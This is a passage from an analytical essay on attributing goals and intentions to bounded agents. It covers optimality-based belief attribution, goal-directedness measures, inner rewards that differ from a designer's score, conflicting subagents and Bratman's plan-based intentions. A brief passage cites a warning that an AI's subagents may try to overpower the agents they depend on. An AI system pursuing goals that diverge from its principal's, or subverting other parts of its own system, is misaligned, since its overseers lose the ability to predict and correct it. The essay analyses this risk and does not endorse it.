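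Any deterministic policy can be interpreted as optimal for some goal, given suitable beliefs. For example, if a program drives a robot into a wall until its battery runs out, an observer can say the robot believes that ever doing anything else would lose its only chance of success. Computer programs are deterministic unless they have a source of randomness, so both the best and the worst program for a machine can be interpreted this way. McGregor and colleagues call this a kind of "no-go theorem". It means that being optimal for some goal can't distinguish agents from other systems. The researchers doubt that such a belief would often be a useful explanation of a real agent's behaviour, but their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another.

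### Beliefs that change over time

Requiring attributions to make sense over time might exclude silly ones. If a robot believes today that a bridge is probably open, and then sees that it is closed, tomorrow's attribution should take this into account. McGregor and colleagues prove that for a policy that is optimal among all policies, updating a permissible attribution always yields another permissible attribution at the next step. The updating follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. However, the agent has to update both on what it did and saw and on not having succeeded yet, even if it may in fact have succeeded.

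Suppose a woman needs to get a message to her brother. She emails him, knowing that there is a 90% chance that he is at home and will read it. Otherwise he is in a hotel and won't. She then has time for one phone call, but can't tell whether he has seen the email. Although he is probably at home, she should act as though the email had failed and call the hotel. If he is at home, he already has the message, so calling there leaves the chance of success at 90%, while calling the hotel raises it to 100%.

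McGregor and colleagues call this rule *value-laden filtering*, because the update depends on the goal as well as the evidence. They also show that one can avoid it by attributing beliefs about a slightly different world, in which success can happen only once. A second message then has no value, and the woman can believe that her brother is probably at home and still see no point in calling him there.

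This consistency requirement doesn't exclude the trivial attributions. If success is impossible now, it will still be impossible after any update. The test world also meets the requirement, because updating turns it into a test of the rest of the policy.

### When the machine has too little memory

To allow for the limits of real machines, McGregor and colleagues also compare a policy only with others in a limited class, such as those a machine with a certain amount of memory could produce. This resembles bounded optimality, although V can use any score, whereas their agents maximise only the chance of succeeding at least once. They find that attributed beliefs may no longer update properly when an agent has limited resources.

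Whether they do depends on *trajectory splicing*. Given two policies in the class and a history of percepts and actions that could occur under either, the spliced policy follows the first policy unless that history occurs, and then switches to the second. The class is *closed under trajectory splicing* if it contains every such spliced policy. The update rule holds for any class that is closed in this way. If it didn't, some other policy in the class would do better than the best policy after some history possible under both. Splicing in that policy's continuation would produce a policy in the class better than the best one, which is a contradiction.

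The class of deterministic policies is closed under splicing, which means following one policy until a particular history occurs and then switching to another. The class of policies that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can run is not closed under splicing if the machine has more than one available action, because the machine must record that the history has occurred and may not have enough memory to do so.

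McGregor and colleagues describe a case in which a machine has as many memory states as there are percepts. It has to make a special opening move and then repeat whatever it last perceived. Doing both perfectly would take one more state than it has, so its best program uses one state for the opening move and gets some of the later repetitions wrong. After the opening move, an agent that had updated its beliefs would see that only the repetitions matter, but the program keeps making the same mistakes.

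Every real machine has finite memory, so splicing can't guarantee that attributions to its best program will update properly, though they still may. If the task is easy enough that the machine's best program is optimal among all policies, the first guarantee applies again. Closure is also sufficient but not necessary. McGregor and colleagues mention a class of policies that isn't closed, those that may use a random choice only once, and believe the rule still holds for it.

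### The absent-minded driver

The most famous example of a decision without memory comes from a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He gets 0 for turning off at the first exit, 4 for turning off at the second, and 1 for missing both.

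If he always does the same thing at an exit, he gets 0 by turning or 1 by continuing. Suppose instead that he continues with probability p each time. He reaches the second exit and turns there with probability p(1 − p), and misses both with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. So if the machine has no memory but can make random choices, its best program is random and does better than any deterministic program.

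The driver's behaviour at an exit is hard to explain by his beliefs and desires. With p = 2/3, he comes to the first exit on every trip and to the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits he comes to are first exits. Suppose he therefore believes he has a 0.6 chance of being at the first. Turning is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 1 if he is at the second exit and 2 if he is at the first, because he will then turn at the next exit one time in three and miss it two times in three. The average is (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 1), which is also 1.6. His beliefs and desires therefore give him no reason to prefer either action, and they can't explain why he continues two times in three rather than half the time. He does so because a program with p = 2/3 does best over whole trips. This is Russell's point that, for a bounded system, one can justify the program but not the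 individual action.

McGregor and colleagues adapt the problem to their framework by imagining an endless row of identical exits and counting only a turn at the second as success. A policy without memory that turns with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the unique best policy without memory. Among all policies, only deterministic ones can be uniquely optimal, but this rule fails when the choice is limited to policies without memory.

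Suppose that an observer attributes to the driver the beliefs and goals described in this problem, and that the driver has just passed the first exit. After the update, he should believe that the next exit is the right one. A driver who almost always turned would then be almost certain to succeed. This driver tosses his coin and succeeds half the time, so the updated attribution isn't permissible.

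In their first paper, McGregor and colleagues write that no attribution to the driver updates by their rule. This is too strong by their own definitions. The world in which success never comes is a permissible attribution for him, as it is for everyone, and it stays permissible after every update. In their second paper, they claim only that the attribution based on his actual problem fails to update. This claim is correct, and it is more interesting because that attribution explains why he tosses the coin.

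### Weighing one attribution against another

If almost anything counts as pursuing some goal, an observer needs a way to tell when a goal explains behaviour well. Several researchers have proposed measures that score an attribution higher if it is simple or predicts accurately, much as Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows the data to be described in fewer bits.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) distinguishes a *device*, a system described directly by how it maps inputs to outputs, from an *agent*, a system described by the function it optimises. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from a system's behaviour, and illustrates this with an object moving around a simple grid. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the method gives simple goals a higher prior probability and assumes that an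 agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random.

A simplified example shows how such a comparison works. Suppose an object makes ten moves on a grid, each north, south, east or west, and every one is the best move towards a particular square. An agent that makes the best move 90% of the time would make all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. It might have been heading for any of 100 squares, so dividing by 100 gives 0.0035. A device that moves at random would produce the same ten moves about one time in a million. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 3,700 to 1 in favour of an agent.

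The result changes if all ten moves were east. A device that moves in one fixed direction 90% of the time explains them just as well as the agent does. There are only four possible directions, so the device's figure is 0.35 divided by 4, or about 0.09, which makes it 25 times as probable as the agent. To tell them apart, the observer has to put a wall in the way and see whether the object goes round it.

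A bounded-optimal program is difficult for this method because its mistakes may not be random. Suppose it never has time to consider detours, so it gets stuck behind every wall but otherwise goes straight to its target. An observer who expects random slips will find it very improbable that they all occur at walls. With enough such cases, the observer may prefer to describe the program as a device rather than as an agent with a goal, even if no other program on that machine would reach the target more often. The observer could instead describe an agent with a goal and a limited ability to plan, but would then have to decide how much complexity the limits add to the description.

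MacDermott and colleagues measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). Given a goal, they construct a range of imaginary agents that achieve it to different degrees and otherwise act as randomly as possible. They find the one that best predicts the real system's behaviour, and MEG is its accuracy minus that of a purely random guess. Accuracy means the average logarithm of the probability assigned to what the system did.

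In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is the agent that does the same, with an accuracy of

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess has an accuracy of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG for getting the cheese is 0.19. For other mice, the same calculation gives these values:

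| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) has two sensible properties: doubling all the utilities doesn't change it, and it is zero for any goal the system can't affect. It is therefore zero in the world where success never comes, because no action there can promote the goal.

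Oddly, the table also gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score for goal-directedness towards it as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and they note that one could easily add a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance.

MEG does not measure how well a program uses its machine. If the mouse's brain is so slow that no program could find the cheese more than 60% of the time, the bounded-optimal program has a MEG of 0.02. A badly written program on a faster machine could find the cheese 80% of the time and have a MEG almost ten times as high. The absent-minded driver in the version with endless exits is an even clearer case. Without memory, his only optimal policy is to choose at random with equal probabilities, so his MEG is zero for every goal. MEG therefore doesn't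 distinguish him from someone who tosses a coin because he doesn't care where he ends up. Everitt and colleagues' later proposal, to measure goal-directedness relative to a system's capabilities, would help with the slow mouse, but it would first require establishing what the mouse is capable of.

When nobody knows the goal, MacDermott and colleagues use the goal with the highest MEG from a set of candidates. The result depends heavily on that set. If it includes every possible way of rewarding the system's actions, one candidate will reward exactly what a deterministic program does. That program then gets the maximum MEG, and the robot at the wall again counts as perfectly goal-directed.

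The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of *goal-directed intelligence*. Roughly, it is the length of the shortest program that would achieve a goal at least as well as the system does, minus the length of a description of the goal and the believed environment. The observer looks for the goal that makes this difference largest. Both trivial attributions then score little or nothing, because the shortest possible program does as well as any other if success is impossible, and a world that tests for one exact policy takes about as long to describe as the policy itself.

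This measure is closely connected to bounded optimality, because it would be almost useless if computing power were unlimited. A short program could then search all possible plans for the best one, and it would be little longer than the description of the goal and the environment, so the difference could never be large. The observer therefore has to count only programs that finish in time on a given machine. Suppose that a game and the aim of winning it take 100 bits to describe, and that the shortest program that plays as well as the system on the same machine takes a million bits, because it has to store a lot of knowledge about good positions. The difference is 999,900 bits. On an immensely faster machine, a 600-bit search program might play as well, and the difference would fall to 500 bits.

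A bounded-optimal program has the highest value that any program on its machine can achieve on the designer's chosen score. The better a program does, the fewer programs do at least as well, so the shortest of these can only get longer. But the highest achievable value may be low. With a deadline of 3 seconds, the best of the three procedures was the reflex. If the reflex takes 20 bits to describe and the designer's aim takes 100, the reflex is the shorter description of the program's behaviour. So a program can be the best for its machine and still give an observer no reason to attribute the designer's aim to it.

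All these measures also depend on choices that behaviour doesn't determine. The length of a description depends on the language, and the shortest program that does a job is usually impossible to find in practice. An observer who adopts a language with a single word for "driving into this wall" will rate that goal as simpler than an observer who has to spell it out.

### Predictions about new situations

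A good summary of past behaviour may still fail to predict what a system will do next. In a comment on jbkjr's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that this makes the intentional stance insufficient for thinking about the risks of AI, which concern what a system will do in circumstances nobody has observed. If an observer says that a system has a goal because the stance has predicted its behaviour so far, she still has to explain why the stance should keep working when circumstances change.

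jbkjr replied that one can require an attribution to predict behaviour in new situations too, but agreed that this takes further assumptions, for instance about the system's architecture or about what its training tends to produce. Shah accepted this. The maze-solving network shows why such assumptions are necessary. In the mazes it was trained on, "it wants the cheese" and "it wants to reach the corner" were equally short and predicted much the same moves. To choose between them before the cheese moved, an observer would have needed to know something about the network itself.

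## Best programs whose inner goals differ from the score

The best program a machine can run may have a goal that differs from the score its designer used to grade it, because a limited agent that aims directly at its score may score lower than one that aims at something else. So if an observer can't tell from a network's moves whether it is after the cheese or the corner, learning that the designer gave points for cheese doesn't prove that the network wants cheese, even if it turned out well.

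### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent receives a numerical reward as it acts and tries to collect as much of it as it can. Designers usually make this number do two jobs: it guides the agent, and it measures how well the agent has done. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), pulled the two jobs apart. The designer keeps her score for grading, and then looks for the inner reward that leads this particular agent to the highest score. If G(R) is the agent guided by the inner reward R, the *optimal reward problem* is to find

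R* = argmax E[U(h)], over all the rewards R that she could give the agent

where h is the history that G(R) brings about and U is the score. The agent never needs to see U. According to Singh and colleagues, the reward function determines the problem that the agent is trying to solve, so if R* differs from U, the agent is trying to solve one problem and its designer is grading it on another.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a designer might want an inner reward that differs from the score because real agents have limits, and a well-chosen inner reward can make up for some of them. They classify agents by whether the designer must use the score as the inner reward or can choose another, and by whether the agent's remaining settings, such as how far ahead it plans, are fixed in advance, the best that the hardware allows, or the best possible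 with no limits. They reserve the name "boundedly optimal" for the agent with the best combination of inner reward and settings that the hardware allows. This agent can't do worse than the best agent the same hardware can run with the score as its inner reward, because the designer could have chosen the score. They conjecture that in many environments it does strictly better.

They also conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate reward, because an unlimited planner guided by the score already finds the behaviour with the highest expected score. Another reward can at best lead it to behaviour that does equally well.

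### Fishing with one step of foresight

Suppose a robot spends ten steps beside a pond. At each step it can rest, pick up a piece of bait, or fish. Catching a fish earns 1 point, and picking up bait loses 0.01 points. If the robot has bait when it fishes, it uses up the bait and catches a fish; otherwise it catches nothing. Its processor is so slow that it can look only one step ahead, so it takes the action with the highest immediate reward and rests if nothing beats resting.

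If the robot's inner reward is the score, it never picks up bait. Without bait, resting and fishing each bring 0, while picking up bait brings −0.01. The robot rests for all ten steps and scores 0. It does this even if its model of the pond is perfectly accurate and includes the fact that bait makes fishing possible, because it plans only one step ahead.

Now the designer adds an inner reward of 0.5 for picking up bait when the robot has none. Picking up bait now brings 0.49, so it does that. With bait in hand, fishing brings 1, resting brings 0 and more bait brings −0.01, so it fishes. It goes through this cycle five times and scores

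5 × (1 − 0.01) = 4.95

Every fish takes one step to get bait and another to catch it, so no program on any machine could do better than the robot's in ten steps. The robot's program is therefore bounded-optimal, and it is guided partly by a reward for collecting bait, which its designer doesn't value and even penalizes.

A robot that looks two steps ahead doesn't need the bonus. Guided by the score alone, it sees that bait followed by a fish is worth 0.99, and it fishes its way to 4.95. (It does need a slight preference for earlier points. Otherwise, with bait in hand, resting first and fishing second looks as good as fishing at once.)

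The inner reward has to suit the agent, but it doesn't have to be exact. Any bonus above 0.01 would work, even one of 100, because the robot gets it only when it has no bait. If the designer instead gave a reward of 2 for every piece of bait, including pieces the robot didn't need, the robot would prefer more bait to fish at every step and finish with a score of −0.10.

The pond example doesn't require an inner reward either. A two-line reflex, "if you have no bait, pick some up; if you have bait, fish", also scores 4.95 and contains no rewards. So the example proves only that the best programs for a machine can include one that compares actions by how well they serve a goal other than the score.

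### Birds and worms

Sorg and colleagues tested their claim in five experiments, four of them in small grid worlds they built. In the first, a simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The score is the number of worms eaten per step. The bird can see where the worm is but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it must plan eight steps ahead to reach the worm.

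A bird guided by the score moves at random when the worm is beyond its planning horizon, because it has nothing to plan for. The researchers therefore added a second inner reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently from the same place. This reward is proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mix of this novelty reward and the reward for eating, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials.

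The inner reward made no difference at a planning depth of zero, because a bird that doesn't plan ignores all rewards, or at depths of eight or more, because the bird could already plan its way to every worm. At depths in between, it helped a great deal. In some cases a bird with the best inner reward did at least as well as a bird that was guided by the score and could plan two steps further. These results fit the conjecture about unlimited agents, but they come from a world where an agent that can plan eight steps ahead is effectively unlimited.

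In the second experiment, the bird had unlimited foresight but could now see the worm only when they were in the same place. Its model treated whatever it currently perceived as the whole state of the world, so it couldn't keep track of which corridors it had already checked. A bird guided by the score ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, one moving at random ate about 1,200, and one with the best inner reward ate about 14,900. An agent that properly tracked where the worm might be ate about 23,000.

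That inner reward gives eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. Repeating a move after ten steps instead of two raises the novelty reward by about 0.40, nearly three times the reward for a worm. Anyone who inferred the bird's goal from its code would say that it mostly seeks novelty and has a minor interest in worms. According to Sorg and colleagues, its model was also wholly inadequate at predicting where the food was. Yet the bird far outscored a program that had the same model and the designer's own goal.

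In the third experiment, the bird's location sensor couldn't distinguish the two squares of a dark room in the middle of the grid. The bird guided by the score kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best inner reward penalised places where the bird's model predicted badly, so the bird took the long way round. The fourth experiment replaced the dark room with a giant fan, which the bird's model also couldn't represent and which usually blew the bird away from the worm.

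| Environment | Random moves | Guided by the score | Best inner reward found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reward tuned for the dark room also worked well with the fan (0.0782 worms per step), as did a version with all its weights rounded (0.0801). Avoiding what it can't predict seems to be a useful aim for this sort of bird in more than one world, so the aim looks less specific to one maze.

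The fifth experiment used a standard problem that Sorg and colleagues hadn't designed, in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The usual reward is −1 per step. An inner reward based on the tip's height did better at every resolution of the agent's internal grid except the coarsest, and changing the reward often helped more than changing the resolution.

These results support the conjecture but do not settle it. Testing it would require finding the best settings for each of the two agents within their computational limits, which Sorg and colleagues call intractable. They compared agents with fixed settings instead, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. They also searched only over agents of one design with different rewards, whereas bounded optimality requires ranking every program the machine can run. A different program of the same size might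 remember which corridors it had checked and not need a reward for novelty.

A companion paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), describes agents whose inner reward changes with experience during their lifetime. An observer who had correctly identified such an agent's goal would have to check it again later, even if the score hadn't changed.

### A second goal, or a hint about the first?

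Alternatively, the fishing robot may want only fish, and the 0.5 bonus may be how its program stores the information that bait leads to fish. On this description, the bonus is a belief fused with a goal, like the states Millikan describes, and the robot's real goal is the score after all.

The size of the designer's bonus, 0.5, gives this some support because it is very close to what bait is worth. A robot that alternates between bait and fish earns 0.99 every two steps, or 0.495 a step. A robot that already has bait is one step ahead and has saved 0.01, so the bait is worth 0.505 to it. But a bonus of 100 produces the same behaviour and the same score, even though it is about 200 times what bait is worth.

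*Potential-based reward shaping*, a technique that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, gives a way to decide when the two descriptions agree. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, she adds to its reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which the agent scales down a reward for each step of delay. The agent thus receives credit for reaching a promising state and pays it back on leaving. Over a run of T steps, nearly everything cancels, and the additions come to

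γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The second term depends only on where the agent started, and the first is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end. All complete plans then keep their ranking, so a planner that looks to the end of the run need not behave differently. A short-sighted planner may behave very differently, because it counts the bonus but not the later deduction.

For the fishing robot, let the potential be 0.5 with bait and 0 without, and let γ be 1. Picking up bait then adds 0.5 to the inner reward, and using it subtracts 0.5. The one-step robot still picks up bait, for an inner reward of 0.49, and still fishes, for 0.5. It scores 4.95, and its inner rewards also add up to 4.95 because the additions and subtractions cancel. With the plain bonus they add up to 7.45, because nothing is subtracted when the robot uses the bait.

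To separate the plain bonus from the potential, suppose that the pond is empty and the robot's model says so:

| Foresight | Inner reward | Score with fish | Score in an empty pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Score alone | 0 | 0 |
| One step | Score plus bonus | 4.95 | −0.01 |
| One step | Score plus potential | 4.95 | −0.01 |
| Ten steps | Score alone | 4.95 | 0 |
| Ten steps | Score plus bonus | 4.95 | −0.05 |
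| Ten steps | Score plus potential | 4.95 | 0 |

The ten-step planner with the bonus picks up bait, gets rid of it by casting into empty water, and picks up more, because the robot can earn the next 0.5 only when it has no bait. The planner already represents that there are no fish, so it would be unreasonable to say that the bonus merely stores a belief about how to get them. With the potential instead of the bonus, the same planner rests, because it calculates that any credit will later be deducted.

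When the addition is a difference in potential, "it wants fish and has a hint about how to get them" and "it wants fish and also wants bait" rank every complete plan in the same way, and more foresight would never make them differ. With any other form of addition, such as the plain bonus, the agent may have a second goal that shows up once it plans well enough to pursue it. The birds' novelty reward can't be a hint, because a bird that keeps moving collects it at nearly every step and never has it subtracted later, while a bird that repeats the same move on the spot gets none. Sorg and colleagues contrast their agents with earlier work on shaping, which aims to help an agent settle quickly on good behaviour, whereas their birds do best if they never settle and keep exploring.

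Even the potential isn't an ordinary belief for the one-step robot. The robot still buys a piece of bait when the pond is empty, although bait is useless according to its model. A belief that bait leads to fish should disappear when the robot learns that there are no fish, but the potential stays the same until somebody edits the number. The designer could have the program recalculate its potentials whenever the model changed, but that calculation is the planning that the processor was too slow to do.

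### Parts with opposed aims

The best program may also contain several goals that conflict. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that, under natural physiological limitations, an optimal system can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even though the system as a whole has a single purpose. The inner conflict that people often use to explain human and animal behaviour is therefore not necessarily wasteful, and natural selection could produce it while acting only on the whole animal.

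A made-up robot illustrates how opposed parts can serve one score. It has to decide whether to enter places that contain both food and danger. The food adds 1 or 4 points and the danger subtracts 2 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely. Staying out scores 0. Entering gives a positive score only when the food adds 4 and the danger subtracts 2, so the best possible average is 0.5.

The wiring allows each part of the robot to read only one gauge. One part reads the food gauge and always pushes to enter, with a force equal to the value of the food. The other reads the danger gauge and always pushes to stay out, with a force equal to the harm from entering. The stronger push wins, so the robot enters in exactly the right cases and scores the full 0.5. Alone, the first part would enter every time and average −1, and the second would never enter and would score 0. A single part that read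 one gauge and aimed directly at the score would enter whenever its reading was favourable and average 0.25.

The two pushes may not really be in conflict. They could also be described as reports that the robot compares to reach a single decision, and nothing it does would contradict that description. Telling the two descriptions apart would require giving the parts new options. For example, if the food part could switch off the danger gauge, it would do so if it aimed at food, but would have no reason to if it only reported on food. This is the same difficulty as with the bait, but it now concerns parts of the program.

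Engineers face a version of this choice when they build a system from many learning agents with no central control. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer say the traditional solution is to give every agent the utility of the whole system. They ask instead which private utility for each agent would lead to the best overall result. In *The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain*, Jimenez-Gomez (2023) models a mind as an automatic system and a cognitive one. The cognitive system has private information, but its utility can't depend on everything that matters. In his model, the best evolution can do is limit the cognitive system's self-control and bias its utility, and this bias creates a conflict between the two systems.

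Livnat and Pippenger's result shows that an optimal system can contain conflict, not that most optimal systems do or that internal conflict is a sign of good design. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) stresses the harmful kind, in which parts of a system subvert the goal of the whole, and gives the example of genes that work against other genes in the same organism. It warns that an AI's subagents may have incentives to overpower the agents they depend on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists preventing such conflict as an open problem, which it calls subsystem alignment. If removing a conflict would raise the score on the same machine, the program wasn't the best one, so bounded optimality permits only conflicts that don't lower the score overall, at least in the environments the designer chose.

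The question of what the robot with two gauges intends has no answer until one says whether it concerns the whole robot or its parts. The robot's behaviour perfectly fits the single aim of entering when the value of the food outweighs the danger, and someone who takes the intentional stance will predict it correctly every time. A technician who opens the robot up finds one part that favours entering everywhere, another that favours entering nowhere, and no part that aims at the difference between food and danger. Both descriptions are true, but only from the technician's can we predict that the robot will walk into every danger if the second part fails.

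Sometimes no single aim fits a system's behavior, even from outside. *Why Subagents?* considers preferences with gaps, where a system stays with what it has instead of choosing between two options. Suppose a delivery robot has two parts, one that favors speed and one that favors safety, and changes its route only if neither part objects. It won't switch from a fast, risky route to a slow, safe one, or from the slow route to the fast one. Yet the robot isn't indifferent between them. It would leave the fast route for one that was slightly faster and equally risky, but it wouldn't leave the slow route for that one. If the first two routes were equally good to it, the improved one would have to be better than both. No single ranking fits these choices, but two rankings with a veto each do. *Why Subagents?* shows how to work out the smallest number of agents needed to represent such preferences,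 which in this case is two.

It is unknown whether large neural networks contain anything of the kind. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes as a central hypothesis that agents consist of interacting subagents with their own preferences, and suggests that identifying them could let engineers intervene on one at a time. There is not yet much evidence that this would work, because researchers have found it hard to isolate even one replaceable goal in a trained network.

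### What evolution rewarded

Humans, Christiano's own example, are the most familiar case of motives that differ from the score. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people want food, company and sleep, and many who want sex use contraception. In their framework, Singh and colleagues treat evolutionary success as the score and an animal's built-in rewards as the inner reward. The computer scientist Scott Niekum points out that animals generate all their rewards internally, and that evolution often rewards activities only distantly related to an animal's ultimate goals.

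The comparison has a weakness as an argument about best programs. Evolution is a clumsy optimiser, and nobody claims that people are the fittest creatures that could run on a human brain. A sceptic could say that better optimisation would close the gap, and that a perfectly optimised human would care only about descendants. The fishing robot is a counterexample, because its designer found the program with the highest possible score and that program's inner reward still isn't the score. The gap comes from the short planning horizon, and better optimisation on the same machine need not remove it.

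More computing power might remove the benefit of giving a program an inner reward that differs from the score. But an unlimited planner that gains nothing from such a reward may also lose nothing by having one. With fish in the pond, the ten-step planner with the bonus scores 4.95, the same as the others. So a perfect score doesn't show what goal a program has, even when the program is very capable.

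We therefore can't infer a program's intention from its score, which matters when we describe a program as "trying to do what its principal wants". Suppose that the robot's owner wants fish, and that the score captures her wishes exactly. The one-step robot guided by the score aims only at what she wants but brings home no fish, while the one with the bait bonus pursues something she doesn't care about and brings home as many fish as possible. If a designer with that processor insisted on a one-step planner whose only goal was the owner's, the robot would score 4.95 points less.

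A robot whose only goal was to catch fish would not be trying to do what its owner wants in Christiano's sense, because it would go on fishing after she became a vegetarian. Scoring a program on its owner's satisfaction doesn't give it the goal of satisfying her. On a slow machine, the best program may instead pursue half a dozen goals that take less computation and usually satisfy her.

Those goals that take less computation can cause more trouble when the agent gets a more powerful processor. In the empty pond, the one-step robot with the bonus wastes one piece of bait. If its designer keeps the same inner reward but installs a processor that can look ten steps ahead, the robot wastes five.

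## Intentions as commitments that save deliberation

A program that can't look far ahead may do better with a goal other than its score. A program that is short of time may also do better if it stops reopening questions it has already settled. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that intentions help people in this way, as commitments that limit how much more thinking they have to do. If he was right, step 4 of the reduction argument involves looking for the wrong thing, because what makes a state an intention is its effect on later reasoning. Limited hardware would then be a reason to expect intentions in a good program.

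### What a plan saves

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe a woman who has decided to attend a meeting. Her plan gives her the problem of how to get there on time and rules out options that would keep her away. It also lets her assume, when she plans the rest of her day, that she will be at the meeting. The plan saves her effort only if it is fairly stable, because if she reconsidered it every few minutes, she would have to weigh all her options again each time.

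Commitments can save a lot of deliberation. Suppose she has six things to settle about her day, with five options for each, which makes 5^6, or 15,625, possible days to compare. If she settles one thing at a time and treats each decision as fixed when she comes to the next, she considers at most 30 options. She may miss the best possible day, because an early choice can rule it out, but she will finish deciding in time to act.

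An agent with unlimited computing power could compare all 15,625 days again at every moment and do whatever looked best. It would not need intentions to save deliberation, although it might still want them for other reasons, such as letting a friend know when to expect it.

Real agents also have limited knowledge, so Bratman and colleagues argue that plans should be partial. Someone can decide to buy a book and leave open which route to take and which credit card to use. She fills in those details later, when she knows more, but she must do so in time to carry out the plan. Leaving details out also keeps plans from clashing. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan simply to buy it.

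### Goals, intentions and predictions

People can have goals they can't achieve together. The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, imagines someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a show near Washington. If the two fall on the same night, she can want to go to both but can't sensibly intend to, because an intention has to fit with her other intentions and her beliefs.

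The address stored in the delivery robot is a goal, since the robot acts to reach it. It is an intention in Bratman's sense only if the robot can reconsider the address but keeps it by default, and uses it to decide which other options to consider.

An intention also differs from a prediction about one's own future. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, repeat a classic example in which a patient intends to have a tooth filled and knows that it will hurt, but doesn't intend the pain. On Bratman's account, the difference is that the patient works out how to get to the dentist, but not how to make sure that it hurts. If the dentist offers her a new anaesthetic, she also doesn't reject it as incompatible with her plans.

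Khaitovich and Özgün add harder cases, in which the intended outcome and the merely foreseen one always occur together. In one, an imaginary monarch spends all tax money on ceremonies, so a citizen pays her taxes if and only if her money goes towards ceremonies. She knows this, yet she may intend only to pay her taxes. They attribute this to her having control over whether she pays but not over how the monarch spends the money. As long as the monarchy keeps its customs, an intention to pay taxes and an intention to fund ceremonies fit exactly the same payments. To tell them apart, an observer has to find out how she reasons, or what she would do if the customs changed.

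Some philosophers object that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that this hardly matters to someone designing an artificial agent, because intentions have a special role in the design whatever they consist of. By the same reasoning, a technician searching for intentions in an existing program could look for a state that poses problems, excludes options and resists change, without first deciding whether it is made of beliefs, desires or something else.

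### A filter and an override

Bratman and colleagues turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. It is an early *belief–desire–intention architecture*, meaning that the agent stores its beliefs, its desires and its intentions separately. It also has a library of plans that it knows how to carry out but hasn't adopted. Suppose that the agent has decided to read a certain book today. It then reasons as follows:

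1. A means-end reasoner finds a gap in the plan, since the agent doesn't have the book, and proposes ways to fill it, such as going to the library or to a bookshop.
2. An opportunity analyser watches for changes in the world and proposes options that are not means to anything the agent already intends, such as attending a free concert.
3. A compatibility filter compares every proposed option with the agent's existing plans and blocks those that conflict.
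4. A deliberation process uses the agent's beliefs and desires to weigh the options that are left, and adds the winner to its plans as a new intention.

The filter must take much less computation than deliberation, or there would be no point in having one. It might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly. A filter this quick will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call it "leaky" when it lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans and "clogged" when it blocks options that don't.

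An agent that never considered options that conflict with its intentions would walk past a fire to return a library book. The design therefore includes an *override*, a list of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. If an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the conflicting intention and deliberates between the two, though it may still keep its original plan.

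Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen, assumes that the picture tube has burnt out, and brings a new one. What happens next depends on what it finds and on whether the override reacts:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, a new tube costs far more |
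| The old tube is repairable, and repairing it is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, deciding costs more than the repair saves |
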